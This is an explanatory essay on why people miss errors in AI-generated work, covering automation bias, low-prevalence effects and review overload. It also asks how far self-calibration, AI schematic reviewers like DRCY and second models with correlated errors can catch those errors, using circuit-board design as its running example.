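Formal proof used to be too expensive for most projects. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs are an ideal job for language models because it doesn't matter if a model makes things up. A small, trustworthy program checks the proof and rejects it if any step is invalid, and the model tries again. Someone who can't check a 200,000-line proof personally can therefore know that it's valid without understanding it or trusting whoever wrote it, though they still have to understand the statement it proves.

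Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives evidence that formal verification now needs fewer resources. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions.

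The project started from fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to check whether it crashes. Software converted these tests into formal statements. A fuzz test can show that a program didn't crash on the inputs it received, while the proof covers every input under 64 megabytes. Testing could not cover all of those inputs, because even a three-byte input has more than 16 million possible values.

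Along the way, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of a memory buffer. These libraries had already been through extensive automatic testing, which is further evidence that software can pass its tests and still contain many bugs.

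EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees apply to 239 specific test programs, so one of the 123 libraries could still fail when someone uses it in a way that those programs don't. The proofs also assume that the processor and operating system behave like their mathematical models of RISC-V and Linux. Most desktop computers use a different kind of processor, and the proofs don't cover the code compiled for it.

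Claude proved that these programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Their output could still be wrong. For instance, an image library that turned every photograph into a blank square might satisfy the same property.

Claude did prove something stronger for zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel. According to OpenNET, the proof shows that the code follows RFC 1950, the published standard for that compression format. This was possible because engineers had already specified in detail what the code should do.

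Specifying what to prove took almost no work for the other proofs, because practically nobody wants a program to crash and the fuzz tests already existed. Chips also have a few general requirements, such as never locking up. But before anyone can prove that a hearing-aid chip amplifies the right sounds, somebody has to define which sounds those are.

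## Why do people miss errors in AI work, even when they could find them?

A person still has to decide whether a formal proof proves the right statement and, after ERC, compare the pins with the datasheet. People trained to do these checks still miss errors. They may be unfamiliar with the particular fault, trust the AI over their own judgment, have stopped expecting errors because errors are rare, or have more to read than they have time for. Most experiments on these causes come from programming and medicine, so the results apply to hardware only where the checking is similar.

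### Not knowing what a fault looks like

An engineer who has spent twenty years on power supplies can miss a badly placed antenna because, like a beginner, they don't know antennas well enough. Omissions are especially hard to notice without knowledge of the subject. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes an AI-written review that seemed competent at first but had left out eleven of the assigned papers, and points out that only someone who knows the field can spot this. Similarly, a schematic with a missing capacitor looks fine unless the reader knows that the chip needs one.

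A lack of knowledge can also stop people from checking at all. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how they deal with false statements from language models. Only 3% explained why they had not verified an answer, and the paper attributes most of the missing checks to a lack of expertise. This is an interpretation of what people wrote, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment.

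Other people sense a problem but can't act on it. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) compares people of different skill levels who have AI write software from plain-language instructions. Many knew the code might be bad, but whether they could do anything about it still depended on experience. Similarly, the owner of a circuit board might notice that the regulator is too hot to touch but not know what to measure.

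*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), the largest planted-error experiment in programming, studied 917 students in an introductory course at the University of Auckland who asked an AI model to write short programs. Whenever the model's code was correct, the researchers' software tried to add a small bug before showing it to the student. After these planted bugs, students edited the code directly more often, and succeeded on their next attempt more often, than after failures caused by their own unclear prompts. But the instructors had warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes, and the platform displayed the failed tests. The experiment therefore measures how well students repair a bug, and gives little evidence about whether they would have noticed it on their own.

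Another class did much worse. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports that Christian Kästner, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, asked students to fix a security flaw in an AI agent. A coding assistant proposed a confident-sounding fix that was completely broken, and about 80% of the students lost points because they believed it. The task and students also differed, so the lack of warnings and failed tests may not explain the whole difference.

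Years of experience do not reliably predict who will catch an error. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 professional software engineers doing security-related tasks with AI assistants. Some had learned to program before AI tools were common, some had adopted the tools mid-career, and some had always used them. The security of their work did not reliably differ between these groups, although a sample of 15 could have revealed only a large difference.

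*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and observed another 14 at work. Developers understood code better when they had written it or when it followed their team's conventions, and seniority did not make the same difference. This seems likely to hold for hardware too. Someone who has used the same power supply circuit on ten boards will notice an odd resistor in it faster than a more senior engineer who has never seen the circuit.

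In that survey, 99.1% of the developers said they had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The figure doesn't show how often this happened. Developers who read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs.

Many people don't read the code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorts scientists' descriptions of how they check AI-written programs. In 52.8% of the descriptions, the scientist ran the code to see whether it produced errors. Only 19.4% mentioned reading it, and 2.8% mentioned a set of tests. Switching on a circuit board is the equivalent check, and it would not reveal a capacitor that keeps the processor powered for 10 milliseconds instead of 20.

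### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. It can make people miss errors they would have found on their own. Researchers measure it by planting errors in AI advice and seeing how much worse people do.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions.

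Doctors given the faulty suggestions chose the right diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. If the three faulty cases accounted for the whole gap, accuracy on those cases dropped by about 37 points.

Two studies of medical images compare people with different levels of experience. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine people read 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Some of the markings pointed to aneurysms that did not exist.

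| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly: AI right → AI wrong | Scans with a false AI finding rated unremarkable: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The brain-scan study is smaller, with 30 readings behind each percentage, but it gives cleaner evidence of bias because the same people had read the same scans without AI. The mammogram figures compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones. Some of the inexperienced readers may have needed the right suggestion to reach 79.7%, so part of their drop may come from a lack of knowledge rather than bias.

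People can also reach the right judgment and then act against it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists rated breast images and decided each patient's next step. When trainees picked the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, their decision about the patient still followed the AI in 19.4% of cases. An engineer might similarly calculate that a regulator will produce 4.42 volts and then assume that the AI must have had a reason.

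People also miss small errors more often than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four.

Other evidence suggests that people are more careful than this. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eyes while they reviewed code, some of it labelled as written by a language model. The developers examined the labelled code as thoroughly as the rest and spent longer on it. People had written all of the code, so the study shows how reviewers respond to a label but doesn't test how many AI errors they would find.

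A hospital trial also found no sign that doctors simply copied an AI system. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that the notes of doctors with the chatbot's help were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors without it. That is reassuring about everyday use, but the researchers did not plant errors for this comparison. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarizes research on diagnostic automation in which people relied more on more reliable systems, but still less than they should have.

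In a schematic review, as in these medical tasks, an expert looks at a picture that already contains a proposed answer. But the engineer can often look up the correct answer. A datasheet gives the regulator's reference voltage, while a radiologist has no document that says whether a shadow is cancer. Automation bias in hardware would therefore mostly mean that engineers don't open the datasheet.

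Engineers probably miss more errors in the parts of a circuit board that are hard to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. An engineer in a hurry might check the resistor values but accept the antenna design without checking it.

### Errors that are rare

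People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect* and have mostly studied it in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts how Jeremy Wolfe's team first measured it. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

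*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% or fewer of searches. The error rate in the rule of thumb about AI work is also 10%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate two reasons why people might miss more targets when targets are rare. People could become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or they could demand more evidence before reporting a target. Prevalence had no reliable effect on the ability to tell them apart, but it had a very large effect on how much evidence people demanded, about 1.8 standard deviations.

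Checkers who become more reluctant to object miss more errors, even if their eyesight and knowledge are as good as before. If checking is modeled as a noisy measurement, a checker who finds 64% of errors with a 5% false alarm rate would find only 37% after becoming reluctant enough to cut false alarms to 1%.

Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average may be lower than 1.8. Caruso and colleagues also found no evidence that professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, were less affected than novices.

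Inattention may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to reduce. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering, though planting known targets among the real ones did help.

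These figures need some care when applied to circuit boards, partly because the prevalence of errors depends on whether the reviewer is judging whole boards or single decisions. A reviewer who checks one decision at a time may see few errors even when many boards are bad. If half of all boards contain one wrong decision out of fifty and the rest contain none, only 1% of the decisions are wrong.

But reviewing a schematic is quite different from visual search. Becker's participants looked for a letter T among Ls and needed about three seconds to decide that it was absent. A schematic reviewer looks for many kinds of fault, some of them unfamiliar, and can spend minutes on one chip. The effect may be weak for a reviewer who compares every pin with the datasheet, because that involves hardly any searching. Scrolling through the drawing to see whether anything looks odd is much closer to the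 laboratory task.

Hardware reviewers also get slower feedback than participants in many experiments. They usually wait weeks for a board to come back and may never hear about a fault that appears in use. The effect was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right, because they kept getting confirmation that there was nothing to find. This evidence suggests the effect would be weaker for hardware reviewers.

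Because of the low-prevalence effect, the planted-error studies may understate the share of errors that people miss in practice. The doctors in Pakistan received wrong suggestions in half of their cases, and the radiologists in 30% of theirs after the first ten, but real AI systems may be wrong much less often. The total number of missed errors can still fall as errors become rarer. In the original low-prevalence experiment, missed targets fell from 3.5 to 0.3 per hundred images.

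### More output than anyone can read

People with the right knowledge and a healthy distrust of AI may still not check its work. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described skimming summaries and approving commands without examining them. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Some deliberately skipped checks on work that mattered little, which can be a reasonable use of time.

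The best-known figures come from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report*, which covers more than 1,100 developers at large companies. Of these, 96% do not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always check it before adding it to the project. Okuneva, a product marketing manager at Sonar, reports that 61% agree that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable", and 38% find AI-written code more work to review than code written by people.

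Sonar sells software that checks code, so it benefits if companies worry about unchecked code. The two headline figures may also make the situation look worse than it is. A sensible developer would not *fully* trust AI code even if it were nearly always right, and a developer who checks it 95% of the time would still count as not *always* checking it. The survey shows that unchecked AI code is common, but not how much of the code goes unchecked or how much of that is wrong.

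LeadDev reports that Sonar calls the difference a "verification gap", although these developers are able to check the code.

Company records better show what happens when the volume of work rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief asked in June 2025 for pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer to double within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

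The number of people reviewing code grew much more slowly than the amount of code.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

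By these figures, 11 of every 100 changes the company used to make had no human reviewer. It later made about 310 changes for every 100 it had made before, and roughly 99 of those 310 had no human reviewer. The number of changes that a person commented on in writing still grew, from 39 to about 65.

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature. This is good evidence against the simple story that AI floods a company with bad code, reviewers give up and the product breaks. The code may have been mostly fine, or the automated reviewers may have caught much of what people no longer looked for.

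However, reverts are an imperfect measure of escaped errors, because somebody has to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. A billing error that undercharges one customer in a thousand could go unnoticed for a year and never appear in the count of reverts.

Reverts can make up a smaller share of pull requests even as their number rises. At the level of AI use in April 2026, there were 1.4 times as many reverts per developer as before, but 1.8 times as many pull requests. Bug fixes per developer grew even faster, to 2.6 times as many. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old bugs or new ones made by AI. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but don't rule out slower damage.

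The result is even less informative about hardware. Customers run a software company's new code every day, so they find many bugs quickly, and the company can undo a bad change within minutes of a complaint. A hardware company can't revert a board that has left the factory. If it halved its reviews, it might see no change in its records until customers started returning products.

In hardware, the cost and delivery time of boards limit how many a person orders. Review work can still pile up, because an AI system can produce a new version after every comment, and each version may change something the reviewer has already approved. A hobbyist with one board and a free weekend has enough time to check the design, but is more likely to lack the knowledge to find its errors.

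Engineering firms can lack both the skills and the time to check designs. In Process Industry Informer's *The Hidden Risks of Engineering Without Proper Checking*, Sean Moran, a chemical engineer with thirty years of experience, writes that very few of the designs he has seen in recent years had received the right level of checking. He blames a shortage of people who know how to design things, and managers who don't allow time for the work. Moran is mostly called in after a design has failed, so he sees an unusually bad sample.

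### Whether relying on AI erodes the skill to check it

Moran advises that AI and simulation software "should only be used by people who do not need them." But if beginners use these tools from the start, it is unclear how they would learn to work without them.

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used logic puzzles to test how AI help affects people's skills. People solved puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. The researchers varied the cost of asking for help, and people asked more often when the cost was low. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, while people who had put more effort into reasoning independently improved more.

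Wu and colleagues controlled the price of help, but participants decided whether to ask for it. Those who were struggling may have asked for help more often and would have improved less even without it. The study's statistical model separates each person's initial ability from their later change, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

They also found that people did worse without AI than their results with it would suggest. An employer who sees an engineer's AI-assisted designs could therefore wrongly conclude that the engineer is ready to review other people's designs.

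How people use AI may matter more than whether they use it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The website does not record who used AI, so Yao inferred it from patterns in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt with fewer quick rounds of debugging. He argues that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted results while one learns from the AI and the other lets it do the practice, and that testing them without AI helps to tell them apart.

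In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study on junior software developers, most participants described learning through AI as shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In a survey by Latif and colleagues, 93.1% of developers agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they could not explain afterwards.

None of this directly measures whether people get worse at finding errors in AI work. The puzzle experiment tested how well people solve problems, and the Codeforces study tested how well they program. But checking work depends heavily on knowing the subject, so people who lose that knowledge probably lose some of their ability to check. The evidence is stronger for learners who never acquire a skill than for experts who lose one. For circuit boards, debugging skill is likely to suffer. That skill saved the monitor circuit, and people usually learn it by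 fixing boards that don't work.

### When AI explanations help a novice

AI can also teach people to find mistakes. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes an AI tutor for people with little prior knowledge of a subject. After each wrong answer, the tutor asked questions that led the learner towards the right one. Learners resolved 64% of their errors this way, and 89% of those who made a mistake resolved at least one. Just adding a personalized explanation of the error to a standard one brought no detectable benefit. The researchers suggest that novices may not be able to understand a detailed explanation.

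Explanations have shown some promise in hardware. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (2025) describes a study in which older language models explained error messages from programs that turn RTL into circuits. About 71% of the explanations were correct and complete, which would already help a student who didn't understand a message. The student would not know which explanations were in the other 29%, but could often find out by making the suggested change and running the program again.

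In both cases, something else had already shown there was an error. The tutor stepped in after a wrong answer, and the design software had rejected the code. A beginner whose board passes ERC and DRC has no error message to ask about.

AI advice can improve a novice's judgment even without such a signal, as long as the advice is good. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model made less experienced doctors significantly more accurate but made no difference to specialists. Biased lists greatly reduced the benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 122 questions that an AI system answered with low confidence. Showing people the system's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had answered correctly, but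 produced no significant gain on the 76 it had got wrong.

An explanation is more useful to novices when it gives them something they can check without trusting the AI. For the regulator that produces 4.42 volts, the statement "the feedback network is correctly dimensioned" leaves the novice with nothing to check. But if the AI explains that the output depends on a reference voltage, states the value it assumed, and cites the datasheet page that lists the actual value, the novice only has to compare the assumed 0.6 volts with the datasheet's 0.8.

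## Can the model, or a second model, find the errors?

If an AI system could identify which of a board's fifty decisions were doubtful, the owner could pay an engineer to check five instead of all fifty. Failing that, a second AI system could review the first one's work. Both methods can find real errors, but there are hardly any published figures on how many they find in circuit boards. AI models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second system is less useful as a check than it seems.

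### Whether a model can flag its own doubtful work

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

Calibration alone doesn't locate errors. A model that gets 90% of boards right and reports 90% confidence in every board is perfectly calibrated, but its owner still can't tell which boards are bad. The confidence also has to differ between good and bad work. Suppose the model instead reports 98% confidence in some boards and 58% in others, and both figures are accurate:

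| Stated confidence | Boards | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 80 | 78.4 | 1.6 |
| 58% | 20 | 11.6 | 8.4 |

The model is still right 90% of the time overall, but an owner who holds back the 20 doubtful boards catches 84% of the faulty ones, and only 2% of the boards that go to the factory are wrong. The owner also has to recheck about 12 good boards.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its factual questions cover fields such as law, health and engineering, and models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly.

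Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The table shows roughly what happens when each model gets 100 questions. The row for Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its rate and its net score (right answers minus wrong ones).

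| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Leaving partial answers aside, about 96% of the answers Argon gives are right, compared with 79% for Opus. Opus still gets the most questions right, so someone who can recognise a wrong answer might prefer it, but Argon might be better for someone who can't.

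These rates can change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% on a revised set of questions.

Companies also use the same term for different measurements. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. Neither figure can be a measure of the same thing as the 51%.

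All of these rates concern factual questions, not designs. Some design errors do come from a wrong fact, such as an incorrect reference voltage for the regulator. A model that declined to guess that voltage would send the owner to the datasheet. But a model that leaves out a capacitor may never have addressed whether the chip needs one, so there is no answer to mark as uncertain. A schematic also needs a value for every resistor, so the model would have to flag uncertain values separately. There seem to be no published figures on how well current models flag errors in their own circuits.

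### How an AI schematic reviewer works

*DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that reviews finished schematics. The system runs on AllSpice Hub, a platform where hardware teams store and review designs, and starts when an engineer submits a design for review. It looks for errors that an electrical rules check misses, such as a reset pin that connects to the wrong circuit or a regulator whose feedback resistors give the wrong voltage.

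The review has five main steps:

1. Software converts the schematic into structured text that lists the components, their pins and the connections between them.
2. An AI agent sorts the components on each page into groups that work together, such as a regulator with its resistors and capacitors, and notes the part numbers.
3. The system looks for each part's datasheet, for example through the distributor DigiKey. One agent selects the pages on pins, limits and example circuits, another condenses them into a summary, and a third scores the summary. If the score is too low, the system tries another source, up to five attempts in all.
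4. Several copies of a review agent separately compare each group's pins with the datasheet summaries. Another agent merges their findings. It gives more weight to findings that recur, and re-examines any that only one copy reported.
5. A final agent combines findings that share a cause, such as two swapped pins. The system then posts comments on the schematic, each with a verdict for every affected pin, the reasoning, a link to the datasheet and a picture of the area.

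The whole process takes less than 20 minutes for a typical ten-page schematic with 50 to 100 different components.

If DRCY works as described, it should catch the regulator that produces 4.42 volts, because it would find the 0.8-volt reference in the datasheet and could redo the calculation.

Running several copies of the reviewer helps catch errors that a single copy sometimes misses. If each copy has an independent 60% chance of finding a fault, at least one of three copies finds it 94% of the time. But if the summary wrongly gives the reference voltage as 0.6 volts, every copy works from the wrong number, and so may the agent that merges their findings. The agent that scores the summary might not catch the error either, because its criteria mostly measure how completely the summary covers the part's features, pins and uses. DRCY also stores summaries for a week, so one misreading could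 affect several designs.

### How well DRCY works

Dumont and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Their paper describes a live demonstration in which a presenter submits a schematic with deliberate errors and shows the audience the resulting comments. Such a demonstration can show that DRCY finds some errors, but not what share of the errors in ordinary designs it finds.

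All four authors work for AllSpice, the company that makes DRCY. They say several Fortune 500 companies, an autonomous-vehicle company and a space company use it. This is some evidence that DRCY is useful to engineers, who would probably abandon a review tool that wasted their time. It is weaker evidence that DRCY would help beginners, who can't dismiss a silly comment in seconds as an engineer can.

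The missing false-alarm rate matters especially because a reviewer makes so many judgments. Suppose a board has 2,000 pins, two of them wrong. If the reviewer finds both errors but also flags 1% of the correct pins, it produces about 20 false findings and two true ones, so about 90% of its findings are false.

Electronic Design's *Can AI Really Review a Schematic?* (2026) argues that generative AI can find errors that rule checkers miss, but becomes an engineering tool only when people can trace each conclusion to sources such as the schematic and the parts list. The datasheet belongs among these sources, since it answers most questions about an individual part. Daniel Rhodin wrote the article on behalf of a company, E-Sharp AB, so it isn't independent reporting. The advice is still sensible, and DRCY partly follows it by linking to datasheets.

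Traceability makes a false finding easier to reject, but it doesn't help catch errors the reviewer missed, because a missed error produces no comment to trace.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faulty designs. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of faulty designs. But if the second reviewer misses 80% of those the first one missed, both miss 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, which is only 6 percentage points fewer than one reviewer misses alone.

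Errors that two designers or checkers tend to make on the same cases are called *correlated errors*. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for their effect. If the reviewers miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the faulty designs, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, then

$$\text{missed by both} = m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

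With no correlation, only the first term remains, which gives the 9%. The 24% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. At a correlation of 1, two reviewers with the same 30% miss rate miss exactly the same designs, so the second catches nothing the first missed.

People make correlated errors too. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students did not communicate with each other. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that different programs failed on the same inputs far more often than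 they would have if their failures were independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 initial tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their errors were independent.

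Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They should have calculated the smallest circle that contains three points, but instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle that passes through them is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages. An ambiguity in the specification caused some other shared failures.

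Using several programs still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419. Voting removed the unusual mistakes, but when two of the three programs shared a mistake, the majority answer was wrong even if the third program was correct.

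*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, that share was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of the prompt, so asking the same model again in different words is probably a weak check.

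### How much a different model helps

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A user could easily mistake their answers for two independent opinions.

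More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The models in this study are now old, but if the pattern has continued, today's best models will agree even more often when they are wrong. The total number of shared errors could still fall, because better models make fewer errors.

Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted mistakes it had also made. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong wherever its own were wrong. A cheap model that reviews a stronger one's work may therefore raise many false alarms.

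Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families of models reduces the errors that both miss. They gave 15 models simple true-or-false claims, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. For this comparison, they used small classifiers that read each model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

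The formula shows why the benefit was so small. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faulty designs, the share missed by both is 16.6% with a correlation of 0.36 and 14.5% with a correlation of 0.26. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but one reviewer missed only 20%, the share missed by both would be 12.6%. A more accurate second reviewer can therefore be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the first reviewer's.

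These experiments don't measure schematic review directly. The programs in the voting studies were separate attempts at the same task, and Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge the same fixed claims. They note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

Paying another company for a review doesn't guarantee independence either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses IEEE 1012, a standard that defines independent verification by technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model, with the same blind spots. The paper concludes that people should measure how often two particular checkers fail together, rather than infer independence from organisational separation. A customer could at least ask which model the review service uses.

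### Other evidence and other methods

Giving the reviewing model new evidence probably helps more than using a different model. If the designing model wrongly gives the reference voltage as 0.6 volts, a second model without the datasheet may make the same mistake. Even the same model has a good chance of noticing the error if it opens the right datasheet. But the reviewer has to read the datasheet itself, because if it relies on the first model's summary, it will inherit any mistakes in that summary.

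A different method can help even more if it brings in information from outside the model, as a multimeter reading does. Dumont and colleagues mention a product from Cady Solutions that turns datasheets into formal rules and checks designs against them. Such rules give the same result every time, but they can contain mistakes, as a constraint solver's data can.

Changing the method without adding information may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues compared the models' written answers with classifiers that read the same models in a different way. The classifiers were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the written answers.

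This ranking is based on what causes the errors, since nobody seems to have compared the three options on circuit boards. None of them helps much when the specification omits a requirement, such as the length of the meetings the audio recorder has to store.

### Using a list of findings that may be wrong

An owner who can't read a schematic can still settle some findings that cite a value on a datasheet page, after confirming that the datasheet is for the exact part ordered. If a finding is vague, such as "the power supply may be unstable", the owner can ask which page or measurement would show whether it is true. If the answer is another general explanation, an engineer needs to check the finding.

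Telling the AI to fix every finding on the list could break circuits that were already right. It is safer to confirm each finding first, change only the affected part of the design, and run the checks again.

The owner can also look for contradictions, as Gorbett and colleagues did. The owner asks in one conversation whether the regulator's output is above 4 volts, and in a separate conversation whether it is 4 volts or less. Exactly one of these is true, so a model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one. Even without knowing which answer is wrong, the owner can see that the question needs a better check.

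This method finds only errors that make a model inconsistent. A model that always uses 0.6 volts will calculate 3.32 volts and answer both questions consistently, so the method can't distinguish its answers from correct ones. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers.

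The owner can roughly estimate how many false alarms a reviewer raises by running it on a published design that many people have built successfully. Most serious faults it reports there are probably false. If it reports ten, then ten on the owner's board are weak evidence that anything is wrong. The owner can then change one resistor in the published design and see whether the reviewer flags it, though a single test gives little information about the detection rate.

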